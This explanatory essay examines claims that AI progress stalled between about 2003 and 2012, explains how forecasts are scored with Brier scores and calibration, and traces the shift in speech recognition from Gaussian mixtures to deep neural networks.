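# Has AI progress since the mid-2000s been slow, and how should old expert forecasts be judged?

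## What "slow progress" can mean and how forecasts are scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people use intelligence to do, such as playing chess, understanding speech or proving theorems. Researchers named the field in the mid-1950s, and for most of the time since, they have disagreed about how fast it is progressing and when, if ever, it will produce a machine with the full range of human abilities.

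Some of the gloomiest assessments came just before the field's fastest growth. In May 2011 Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told an MIT symposium that robotics had advanced a great deal in the 1960s and 1970s and "then something went wrong" (InfiniteMIT, *Brains, Minds and Machines*, 2011). A year later the physicist David Deutsch wrote that work on artificial general intelligence had made "no progress whatever" in six decades (abridged essay, Oxford Martin School, 2012). Within a few years deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had spread through speech recognition, image recognition and translation.

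Both men made a stagnation claim, meaning a statement that AI research has made little or no progress over a stated period. Such a claim can be well informed but badly timed. It can also be true as its author meant it but false as most listeners understood it, because "slow" has at least four meanings here.

### Four meanings of "slow"

In the narrowest sense, "slow progress" means that scores on benchmarks improve slowly. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems over time. For example, it might be a collection of recorded telephone calls with correct transcripts, scored by the share of words a program gets wrong. If the best error rate falls from 20% to 10% in five years, people with opposite opinions about progress can check that figure, but it covers only those recordings. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score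 so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Scores then level off because the test has a ceiling, not because research has halted. Researchers respond with harder tests, or with indices that combine many benchmarks on one scale.

Progress can also be slow relative to what researchers promised, and they promised a lot early on. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Deutsch recalls that the mathematician Alan Turing expected in 1950 that by 2000 people would speak of thinking machines without fear of contradiction, and that the novelist Arthur C. Clarke expected the same by 2001. Measured against those dates, the state of the field in 2011 was a disappointment, however well individual programs performed. But this judgment depends on the forecasts as much as on the results, and the same progress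 would look faster if the forecasts had been more modest.

Progress can also be measured against human ability as a whole. MIT News' *Of minds and machines* reported that at the MIT symposium the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum said that, with a well-defined task and enough resources, one could build a system that matched human experts at it. He added that no robot could learn languages, play chess, negotiate a job offer and get along with people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a set of keys out of his pocket and said he was not at all confident that he could design a robot to do the same. He thought a robot-controlled flight from Boston to Los Angeles would be far easier. Deutsch had a stricter standard for general intelligence, the ability to create new explanations. He regarded game players, search engines and chatbots as unrelated to general intelligence, so no number of them would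 have counted as a step towards it. Distance to human ability has no agreed unit, so a claim that the field is "no closer" is hard to disprove until the field is very close.

AI's economic effect is a separate measure of progress. Some years into the spread of deep learning, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson acknowledged a number of breakthroughs but asked why productivity gains were missing, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations*. A technique can work in the laboratory for years before firms buy it and reorganise their work around it, so slow economic gains may reflect slow adoption by firms more than slow research.

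Whether IBM's quiz program Watson counts as fast or slow progress depends on the measure. Introducing the 2011 panel, the MIT neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio named it among several recent successes, along with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Watson had just defeated two human champions at the television game *Jeopardy!*. Poggio said that each of these successes performed at human level in a narrow domain, but that none was intelligent. Judged by its result on a fixed test, Watson was fast progress. It was late and partial compared with a promise to solve the whole problem within a generation of 1967, and unlike a person, it could do only one thing. Its win also did not move any productivity statistic.

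### From symbolic AI to deep learning

The research that Minsky missed was mostly symbolic AI. Its practitioners wrote knowledge as human-readable symbols and rules ("if the animal has feathers, it is a bird") and had the computer reason over them by logic and search. Early results were good, with programs that played checkers and chess, proved geometry theorems and solved analogy puzzles from IQ tests, as American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) recounts. But by the 1970s, according to American Heritage, nobody could come close to making a computer understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does.

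Disappointing results have twice led to a collapse in funding and interest, which researchers call an AI winter. In 1966 a committee appointed by the US government reported sceptically on machine translation, and the government cut its support. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill found, in a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, that no part of the field had produced the impact its researchers had promised, and the British government ended support for AI research at most universities. Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if–then rules. They proved expensive to maintain and often failed on cases their builders had not foreseen, and the market for them collapsed towards the end of the decade. Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory for most of its existence, told the 2011 panel that the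 field had gone wrong in the 1980s because the discovery that AI was useful had distracted it with commerce, and because the end of the Cold War had changed what sponsors would pay for. Results on particular tasks can keep improving during an AI winter.

Speech and language research changed its methods during the second AI winter. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers largely stopped writing rules and let programs estimate probabilities from large collections of examples, such as which word tends to follow another or which French phrase tends to accompany an English one. People who worked this way had little sympathy for Minsky's complaint. Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, a linguistics blog post written days after the panel, called his account the opposite of the general view in related fields, where most people thought that classical AI had sunk into a swamp and that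 practical progress had resumed in the 1980s with statistics. A former student of Minsky's wrote in to explain that Minsky wanted to know how the mind is organised, and that from this point of view statistics could be a useful tool but never the centre of the subject. The two sides therefore judged progress differently, Minsky by insights into the mind and the statistical researchers by programs that worked. Even some who welcomed the statistical turn doubted its depth. The linguist Martin Kay, quoted in the same post, called such statistics an "ignorance model", a stand-in for all the knowledge of the world that the programs lacked.

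Neural networks had a separate history. Minsky built an early one in 1951, but *Perceptrons*, the book he published with Seymour Papert in 1969, helped sideline the approach until the 1980s. MIT Technology Review's *What Marvin Minsky Still Means for AI* (2016) adds in the book's defence that it identified problems researchers had to overcome before neural networks became powerful.

Neural networks came back as deep learning. A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. To train a network on photographs, engineers feed in a picture, compare the output with the correct label, and use a procedure called backpropagation to work out which small change to each weight would reduce the error. They make those changes and repeat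 the process with the next picture, millions of times. Nobody writes rules about whiskers or ears. "Deep" means that the network has many layers. In a network for images, the early layers usually come to respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to whole objects. MIT Technology Review (2017) pointed out that the method for training such networks dates from the mid-1980s, but it lacked enough data and cheap enough computing until about 2012. Poggio timed the revival better than most when he told the 2011 symposium that enthusiasm for AI returns roughly every 25 years and that the next wave was due, partly because of the computing power then available.

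### Resolution, the Brier score and calibration

Scoring a forecast requires criteria for resolution, the decision on whether the forecast event happened. Turing's forecast for 2000 has no clear resolution because it depends on what people could say without expecting contradiction. Modern surveys try to define events more clearly. AI Impacts, a research group specialising in AI forecasts, surveyed machine-learning researchers for its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The survey's central event was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines being able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and not adoption, so the continued employment of human workers would not by itself show that HLMI had failed to arrive. For narrower tasks, the survey defined "feasible" to mean that one of the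 best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. This is fair to forecasters, who don't have to guess what companies will choose to build, but it means the judge must decide what a laboratory could have done. The exact wording of a question can also determine whether a forecast came true. One item asked when a machine would beat the best players of the computer game StarCraft 2 "given a video of the screen", and a program that read the positions directly from the game's software would not meet that condition.

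When a forecast can be settled depends on whether it says something will or won't happen by a given date. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises an argument by Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, that superhuman AI would not bring about a "singularity" by 2045. Events could prove him wrong in any year before then, but he can't be proved right until 2045 is over. An optimist who predicts a singularity by 2045 could be proved right early, but can't be proved wrong until the year ends.

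Once an event has resolved, the usual measure is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. Meteorologists had quarrelled for more than half a century over how to verify forecasts, wrote Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, one writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts that from the stated probability, squares the gap, and averages over all the forecasts. Lower is better. (Brier's original scale gives values twice as large.)

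Take a forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance. If it happens, the gap is 0.8 and the score 0.64. If it does not, the gap is 0.2 and the score 0.04. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a natural mark to beat. Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. If a forecaster really believes that the chance is *q* but states *p*, the score she should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

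The last term does not depend on what she states, so she does best by stating her honest belief, *p* = *q*. If her belief is 20%, she expects a score of 0.16 if she states it, 0.20 if she rounds down to 0%, and 0.25 if she hedges at 50%. One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, and a forecaster who sensibly said 20% then scores 0.64.

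Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. Checking it takes a stack of forecasts. The forecasting researcher Kolassa gives a worked example with 64 of them, of which 30 came true:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
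| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

This forecaster is well calibrated in the middle of the probability range but overconfident at both ends. Two of the eight events he ruled out took place. His Brier score is 0.199. Good calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. A rival who knew only that 30 of the 64 events would happen, and so said 47% every time, would be perfectly calibrated but have a worse score, 0.249, because his forecasts wouldn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

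### The 50% year

Forecasters usually give a date for human-level AI, most often quoted as the 50% year, by which they think it is as likely as not to have arrived. This year is the median of one forecaster's probability distribution. Surveys then report the median of all respondents' answers. In the 2016 survey, the median answers were 15 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 40 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance.

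A forecaster who held exactly those numbers would have a 50% year of about 2056. If 2056 passes without HLMI, her Brier score for that date is 0.25, the same as if HLMI had arrived, because she gave each outcome a 50% chance. She need not give up on HLMI either, since half of her probability remains. Most of that half lies before the 100-year mark, so she should now put the chance of HLMI in the following 60 years at 80%.

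The passing of the date is weak evidence against her forecast. If a rival had given only a 10% chance by 2056, he had assigned 90% to what then happened and she had assigned 50%, so the evidence favours him by 1.8 to 1. A strong case would need misses on many separate events. A calibrated forecaster would see ten unrelated events all miss their 50% dates only about one time in a thousand. Ten people missing on the same event is not equivalent, because they share a single outcome. A miss at the 10% or 90% date is more informative than one at the 50% date. The forecaster receives a penalty of 0.81 if the event has still not happened by its 90% date, or if it has already happened by its 10% date.

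A 50% year also depends on the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and others for the chance that it would exist within 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 40 years, while the second group's median answer was 30%.

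## The claim that AI had stalled, 2003 to 2012

Minsky and Deutsch attached no probabilities to their claims that AI had stalled, so nobody can give them a Brier score. Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves, who wrote another well-known sceptical essay in 2011, named a year, 2045, that has not yet arrived. It is easier to check what all four meant by progress, whether their descriptions fitted the field at the time, and whether their reasons for expecting slow progress held up.

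### Minsky and common sense

Minsky had been making his complaint for years before the 2011 symposium. In a 2003 speech at Boston University, he said that "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s". The Kurzweil Library's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003), a digest of a Wired News story, says he also accused researchers of giving up on building a fully autonomous, thinking machine. He thought the worst fad was "stupid little robots", and said graduate students wasted three years soldering and repairing them. The researchers he criticized said they felt a bit insulted, though according to Techdirt's *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* (2003), nobody seemed very surprised.

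Minsky's example of what the field had neglected was common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing it. People know, for instance, that a string can pull a toy but can't push it. The one large project on the problem was Cyc, whose staff had been typing such facts into a computer as logical statements since 1984. In *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped*, Davies (2005), a researcher who called Minsky his hero, took the speech as an attack on everyone in the field, himself included, but largely agreed with it. He had also grown dissatisfied that so few of his colleagues were trying to reproduce human-level intelligence.

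In 1993 Minsky blamed the neglect on "physics envy", meaning the wish to reduce the brain to a few simple formulae (Scientific American, *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*). He believed that the mind has many methods for coping with even one simple problem, and that researchers who divided the field into ever smaller specialties would never find out how those methods work together.

So Minsky was measuring progress by distance to human ability, and on that measure his complaint was fair in 2003, because no program had the common sense of a small child and few people were working on it. But it overlooked progress elsewhere in the field, where statistical methods had been improving speech recognition and translation for years. Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005) objected that critics of AI move the goalposts. In the 1960s people said that computers would never beat humans at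 chess because chess required intelligence, and once computers were winning regularly, chess no longer counted. That is a reasonable complaint about many critics, but it barely weakens Minsky's case, because common sense had been a stated goal of AI researchers since the 1950s.

Minsky wrongly assumed that common sense would have to come from people working on it directly. Programs trained to predict text, with no hand-written facts about strings, later passed the Winograd test, a set of pronoun puzzles designed to require common sense. His defenders can still cite his view that neural networks alone would never produce genuine intelligence. MIT Technology Review reported in 2016 that many AI researchers, including pioneers of deep learning, were beginning to agree. The view has become hard to test because developers now combine neural networks with search procedures, calculators and ordinary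 program code, and it is unclear whether the result still counts as a neural network alone.

### Dartmouth, July 2006

Three years after the Boston speech, Minsky was a guest of honour at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. It marked fifty years since the 1956 Dartmouth Summer Research Project, which researchers usually treat as the start of the field. In *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, published in AI Magazine, the philosopher James Moor (2006) reported that five of the original participants attended: Minsky, John McCarthy, Oliver Selfridge, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. McCarthy, who usually gets the credit for the name "artificial intelligence", admitted that the 1956 project had disappointed him as a collaboration. People had come at different times and kept to their own research.

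Most of the speakers did not describe a stalled field. The roboticist Daniela Rus said that fifty years earlier there had been no robots in the modern sense, only fixed machines for specific jobs. By 2006 robots vacuumed homes, explored the oceans and travelled over Mars, and one had won a 132-mile race across the Mojave Desert. These robots were descendants of the little robots that Minsky had called a waste of time. At Dartmouth, Minsky complained that too many researchers did what was popular and published only their successes, and he argued that AI could never be a science until they published their failures too.

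The speakers disagreed about methods. McCarthy still favoured logic, and Ronald Brachman argued that the field had grown from the 1956 proposal's idea that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. The mathematician David Mumford replied that probabilistic methods had gradually displaced "brittle logic" over the same fifty years. Expert systems had been brittle in that they could fail on unfamiliar cases, where a probabilistic program can still make its best guess. Eugene Charniak said that statistics had taken over natural language processing "because it works".

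Researchers also disagreed about whether AI needed psychology. Pat Langley insisted that they would have to return to studying human thought to reach human-level AI. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, replied that his team's statistical methods could now translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, though nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic or could have explained how to translate it.

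Moor wrote little about neural networks in his account. In one sentence he reported that Simon Osindero, who was working with Geoffrey Hinton, "discussed more powerful networks". That same month Hinton, Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a method for training networks with many layers. Earlier attempts to train all the layers at once had mostly gone badly, so they trained one layer at a time, each on the output of the layer below, and then adjusted all the layers together. Many researchers date the revival of deep learning to that paper, although they later found that with more data and computing power they could skip the layer-by-layer stage. Minsky told the conference that progress would depend on a few bright researchers who pursued their own good ideas and ignored fashion. That description fits Hinton, who had kept working on neural networks through long periods when few others were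 interested in them. Minsky had dropped them before the 1956 meeting because he thought other approaches were more promising.

The organisers also asked what AI would be like in 2056. Minsky gave no date. These are the other veterans' answers as Moor reports them, with that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also spoke:

| Speaker | Projection in 2006 | When one could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Human-level AI is likely by 2056 but not assured | On arrival, or at the end of 2056 |
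| Selfridge | Computers will plan more and have feelings by 2056, but will fall short of human level | Wrong on arrival of human-level AI, otherwise 2056 |
| More | Machines are very unlikely ever to match human imagination | Never confirmed, since it has no end date |
| Solomonoff | Really smart machines are not that far off | Unclear, with neither date nor definition |
| Kurzweil | A machine able to pass the Turing test within 25 years | 2031 at the latest |

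The Turing test measures whether a judge who converses in writing can tell a machine from a person. Many in the room disagreed with Kurzweil, but those who had been in the field since its founding were also divided. McCarthy and Solomonoff were broadly hopeful, while Selfridge and More were doubtful. Moor reminded readers that Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, had expected a computer chess champion within ten years, when it actually took forty. In 1980, say, Simon would have looked like a failed forecaster, and sceptics would have had little way of knowing that only his date was wrong.

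The attendees also answered an informal seven-question poll, and writers on AI forecasting have cited one of its results ever since. Asked when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", 41% answered "More than 50 years" and 41% "Never", according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*. Taken at face value, these answers mean that about four in five attendees expected no human-level machine before 2056.

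The poll's results should not be taken at face value, for several reasons. AI Impacts could not find out how many people answered. The forecasting writer Luke Muehlhauser thought that many of them were probably students. Moor's account partly supports him, since the US defence research agency DARPA had paid for several dozen students to attend, though these were graduate and postdoctoral students. The wording is a worse problem. "Every aspect of human intelligence" echoes the 1956 proposal, but Muehlhauser pointed out that some respondents may have taken it to include consciousness. A person could then answer "never" and still expect machines to do all human work within a few decades. The original record of the poll has also gone offline. The poll supports only the modest conclusion that doubt about human-level AI, strictly defined, was common at a gathering of people interested in the field.

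### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

Kurzweil was the target of the 2011 essay. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technologies such as computer chips improve exponentially and that the rate of growth itself keeps rising, so that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its opening years. From this he inferred that a singularity, the point at which machine intelligence outruns human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable, would come by 2045. Allen and Greaves answered in MIT Technology Review with *The Singularity Isn't Near*. Following the summary by AI Impacts, one can set out their argument like this:

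1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, so faster chips will not produce it by themselves.
2. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. A detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of brain science. But discoveries in that science, such as neuroplasticity (the brain's capacity to rewire itself), come irregularly, and the field shows no sign of exponential growth.
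4. Copying a brain would not avoid the problem. Even a good scan shows only the parts, and to make the copy run one must also know how the parts behave.
5. Building from scratch was a distant prospect, because AI research was not improving exponentially either and would run into the same difficulty.
6. Human-level AI, and with it the singularity, is therefore unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves called the difficulty the "complexity brake". In a passage that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. A computer contains billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job. They concluded that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn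 more", a line that The Dish quoted in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011).

Two replies appeared within days. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book whose title he had borrowed, since he cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil's main argument was that the brain's design has to fit into the human genome, which he estimated compresses to about 50 million bytes. That is far too little to specify every connection separately, so much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns, and scientists would need to understand only those patterns. This is a good answer to the claim that every structure is unique, but a weaker answer to the complexity brake, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand once cells have grown, interacted and learned from experience.

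In the other reply, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), Cannon argued that engineers could build a human-level machine by scanning and simulating a brain, without understanding it. Step 4 was meant to rule this out, and nobody has yet built such a machine this way. But Cannon was right that understanding might not be necessary.

That premise failed at step 5. Allen and Greaves assumed that people building an intelligent program from scratch would have to know how cognition works, because they would need to write that knowledge into the program. The developers of language models instead wrote a training procedure that adjusted the weights of a very large network until it predicted text well. The models acquired their abilities through this training, without a theory of cognition to guide it. By February 2026, even the critics Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus acknowledged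 in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such models were fluent across many domains and had in some cases correctly solved open problems in mathematics.

The premise had some support in 2011. Many researchers shared it, as Langley's speech at Dartmouth shows, and the expert systems of the 1980s had failed much as Allen and Greaves would have expected. Norvig's Arabic translator was already evidence against the premise, though a reader could fairly have dismissed it as success at one narrow task. AI Impacts identified a weakness that readers could have seen at the time. The essay gave no measure of how fast AI or brain science was advancing or how far either had to go, so its claims that progress was slow and the goal far off did not establish that the goal would not be reached by 2045.

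Allen died in 2018, but others could still defend the essay. It allowed for rare, unexpected insights that would speed up progress, and large-scale training might count as one. Brain science has not accelerated as Kurzweil's timetable seemed to require, so Allen and Greaves may have been right that complexity would slow it, and wrong only about how much that would matter to AI.

### Deutsch and "no progress whatever"

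Deutsch's claim sounds the most extreme of the three, but he was more confident than many sceptics that human-level machines are possible. He argued from the universality of computation, the principle that a universal computer with enough time and memory can perform any computation that a physical object can. The brain is a physical object, so some program must exist that does what it does. In 2012 he thought most people had wrongly declared artificial general intelligence (AGI) either impossible or imminent.

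In the passage quoted by ArnoldIT's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he credited AI with an "accelerating stream of marvelous and useful functionalities", some of which had arrived sooner than people had recently foreseen. But he denied that they led anywhere near AGI. He wrote that nobody could reach it by improving programs at the tasks they already performed, "no matter by how much". He dismissed Watson as a search engine that had won a "word-association database-searching game". His claim of "no progress" therefore referred only to his own strict standard, the creation of new explanations.

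Some readers thought that even on those terms zero was too low. In a LessWrong discussion, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one commenter called probabilistic graphical models a very important advance. These models represent how events depend on one another (rain and sprinklers both make wet grass more likely) and let a program update its probability estimates as evidence comes in. Deutsch would not have accepted the example, because he does not think that minds create knowledge by adjusting probabilities. He and the commenter disagreed about what thinking is, so counting AI's achievements could not have settled the dispute.

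The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had helped to popularise the term AGI, published a longer reply in October 2012. He agreed with Deutsch that AGI was possible and that nobody had built it, but he rejected the idea that the field was waiting for a philosophical breakthrough. He attributed the lack of AGI to three more practical problems: weak computers, little funding for work on general intelligence, and the difficulty of making the many parts of a mind work together in one system. Later events fit the first two explanations well. Programs became much more general as computing power and money grew, without a new philosophy of knowledge coming first. The third fits less well, since developers got single networks to translate, summarise and program without joining up separately designed parts. Deutsch can reply that none of this vindicates Goertzel, because Deutsch considers language models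 no closer to AGI than Watson was.

Deutsch has said much the same since language models became widely used. In late 2023 he debated the subject with the psychologist Steven Pinker in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He said he would not want anyone to take ChatGPT away from him and that better AI would be useful in every walk of life, but he saw "no sign of AGI on the horizon". Pinker, who is also sceptical of the concept of AGI, objected that ChatGPT was "pretty creative" and mentioned a poem about electrons on Deutsch's website. Deutsch answered that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

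Deutsch used "creativity" to mean something more specific than novelty, and he illustrated it with nuclear power. If someone in 1900 had asked what knowledge would supply the electricity of 2000, nobody would have named the properties of the uranium atom. A machine limited to the ideas that seemed relevant in 1900 could never have invented nuclear power. A creative system must therefore be able to depart from any topics and goals its makers give it. For that reason, Deutsch thinks a creative machine could not be obedient. In a talk summarised in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he called an AI program the opposite of an AGI.

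This makes his claim hard to refute with any list of tasks, and others resist such lists too. When a commentary in the journal Nature said in early 2026 that language models already had general intelligence, Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, called it the latest claim that AGI is here "if we squint". Quattrociocchi and his co-authors objected that its supporters had changed the definition. They argued that the term originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, which high benchmark scores do not establish. They have a point about the definition, but it does not support "no progress whatever", because a system can fall short of general intelligence and still be much closer to it than anything that existed in 2012.

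Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later asked Deutsch about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of fitting gravity together with quantum theory, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had reached the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. A language model that did this would prove him wrong about language models, but we would learn very little from a machine's failure, because no human physicist has solved the problem either.

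## Speech and image recognition before and after deep learning

Unlike Minsky and Deutsch, the writer Robert Fortner based his claim of stagnation on a published measurement. He wrote in *Rest in Peas* (2010) that the accuracy of computer speech recognition had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80% on ordinary conversation, while people managed as much as 98%. In 2017, the best programs got about 95% of words right on a standard test of telephone conversations.

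Researchers usually report the opposite of accuracy, the word error rate. They compare the program's transcript with a reference transcript by careful human listeners, and count the words it got wrong (substitutions), left out (deletions) and added (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

Suppose a speaker says "she can recognise speech in a noisy room", which is eight words, and the program writes "she can wreck a nice beach in noisy room". It has replaced "recognise" with "wreck" and "speech" with "beach", added "a" and "nice", and dropped the "a" before "noisy". Five errors in eight words give an error rate of 63%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. Fortner's 80% accuracy corresponds to an error rate of roughly 20%.

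Fortner attributed the flat line to the limits of guessing. When two phrases sound alike, a recogniser picks the one that is more common in written text, so it prefers "serve as the inspiration" to "serve as the installation". More text makes the guesses better, and the supply had grown from about a million words in the 1980s to the trillion-word collection that Google released in 2006. But Fortner reported that neither more text nor more computing power had helped after 2001, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found no change when they checked again in 2006. He concluded that sound and statistics do not carry enough information, and that a machine would have to understand what people mean. Attempts to supply grammar and word meanings had stalled too. In 2005 Microsoft had shelved MindNet, a program that built a network of meanings out of dictionary definitions. Turing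 had hoped that teaching a machine to understand speech would lead to artificial intelligence. Fortner thought that artificial intelligence would have to come first, and that the field had achieved neither.

People in the industry objected within days. Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of SpeechCycle, called the essay "provocative, yet poorly informed" in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He argued that an accuracy figure means nothing without its context, since commercial telephone systems with a narrow task got well over 90% of words right. He was correct that the task matters a great deal. *Learning string edit distance* reports that in the summer of 1996 the same technology made errors on more than 45% of words in telephone conversations and on fewer than 5% in speech read aloud. But Fortner had specified conversation, so this did not answer him. Gizmodo's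 *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* pointed out that Fortner had overlooked mobile phones, where people were already using voice search, but his claim was about accuracy rather than adoption. A reader of the economics blog EconLog (2010) passed on a reply by Jeff Foley, who maintained that accuracy was still improving.

Pieraccini also predicted, without offering evidence, that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a better method, and students at the University of Toronto were already working on one.

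### Was the line really flat?

Fortner drew on a chart of results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had run public evaluations of speech recognisers for years. He believed that NIST had last tested conversational speech in 2002, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests of telephone conversations in 2002, 2003 and 2004. These tests belonged to a new series. An older series, Conversational Telephone Recognition, had closed in 2001, as NIST's *Benchmark Tests* (2007) records.

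In March 2000 the best system, from Cambridge University, had an error rate of 19.3% on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls between strangers who had been given a topic. NIST (2000) reported 25.4% for the same system when it included CallHome, which contains calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually. In 2003 the best system in NIST's evaluation had an error rate of 20.4%. NIST used different recordings that year, so the 19.3% and 20.4% rates don't show that there was no progress in those three years.

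On a fixed set of recordings, however, error rates fell between 2003 and 2004. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports that IBM's 2004 system had an error rate of 16.1% on the 2003 test, about a fifth lower than the previous year's best. IBM used the same general type of recogniser, with better training methods and about ten times as much transcribed speech. Fortner was therefore wrong that more data had made no difference since 2001.

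From 2005 NIST turned to recordings of meetings, which are much harder because the microphones are far from the speakers and people talk over each other. In 2007 the best systems still got 40% to 50% of the words in these recordings wrong. The official graph of error rates on telephone speech could not show further improvement, because nobody was adding new results to it.

Progress probably did slow after 2004. DARPA's programme for this kind of research had ended, and Pieraccini acknowledged that the agency had moved its money to homeland security projects after the attacks of September 2001. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) describes 2004 as the "height of technological development" for the old type of recogniser. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from the method reaching its limits and how much from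 the loss of funding and of a public scoreboard. The evidence for a plateau is decent for about 2004 to 2010, but poor for the years just after 2001 that Fortner wrote about.

### How neural networks replaced Gaussian mixtures

Before 2010 nearly every leading recogniser worked in the same way:

1. The program cuts the recording into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds, with a new one every 10 milliseconds, and reduces each window to a short list of numbers that describe the strength of different frequencies.
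2. A pronouncing dictionary breaks every word into basic speech sounds. IBM's 2004 system had 45 of them, each with three successive states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. This is the hidden Markov model. "Hidden" means that the program observes only the sound and must infer the states, and "Markov" that the chance of the next state depends only on the present one.
3. For every state, a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves) estimates how probable the measured numbers would be if the speaker were in that state.
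4. A language model estimates how probable each sequence of words is, from counts of short word sequences in text.
5. A search procedure looks for the word sequence *W* that makes *P*(*W*) × *P*(*A* | *W*) as large as possible, where *A* stands for the acoustic measurements.

Researchers first used deep learning to replace only the third step. A neural network takes several neighbouring windows of sound and gives a probability for each state. The search needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, so engineers apply Bayes' rule and divide the network's output by how common that state is:

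*P*(sound | state) ∝ *P*(state | sound) ÷ *P*(state)

Speech researchers could leave the dictionary, the language model and the search as they were, which made the new method easy to try and to compare with the old one.

In 2009 Hinton's students Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl showed that such networks could identify speech sounds better than Gaussian mixtures in a small collection of read sentences. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft tried the method on Switchboard. Trained on the same 309 hours of speech, a recogniser with Gaussian mixtures had an error rate of 23.6% and one with a deep network had 16.1%. The Gaussian version needed about 2,000 hours to reach 17.1%. The Microsoft system was much simpler than IBM's 2004 entry and had none of the elaborate adjustment to each speaker. By 2015, according to Saon and colleagues, several laboratories could easily reach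 12% to 14% with simple systems.

Two differences between Gaussian mixtures and neural networks help explain why changing this one component improved results so much. Each Gaussian mixture learns its state only from examples of that state, and rare states have few examples. In a neural network all the states share the earlier layers, so an example of one sound also improves the features used for the others. IBM's experience fits this explanation. Its researchers had seen no benefit from distinguishing more than about 10,000 states with Gaussian mixtures, but they used 32,000 with networks. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) describe the second difference in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*. For decades engineers had reshaped the sound measurements to suit Gaussian mixtures, which discarded information. Networks could start from something closer to the raw sound and find their own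 features.

Researchers next adopted recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and pass a summary of what has come before to the next step, so they can use context from much earlier in the sentence. Researchers used them to process the sound and also in the language model, where counts of short word sequences had been the standard for decades. The last change was to end-to-end models. An end-to-end model is one network that turns sound directly into text, and its developers train it as a whole, without a hidden Markov model or a separate pronunciation dictionary.

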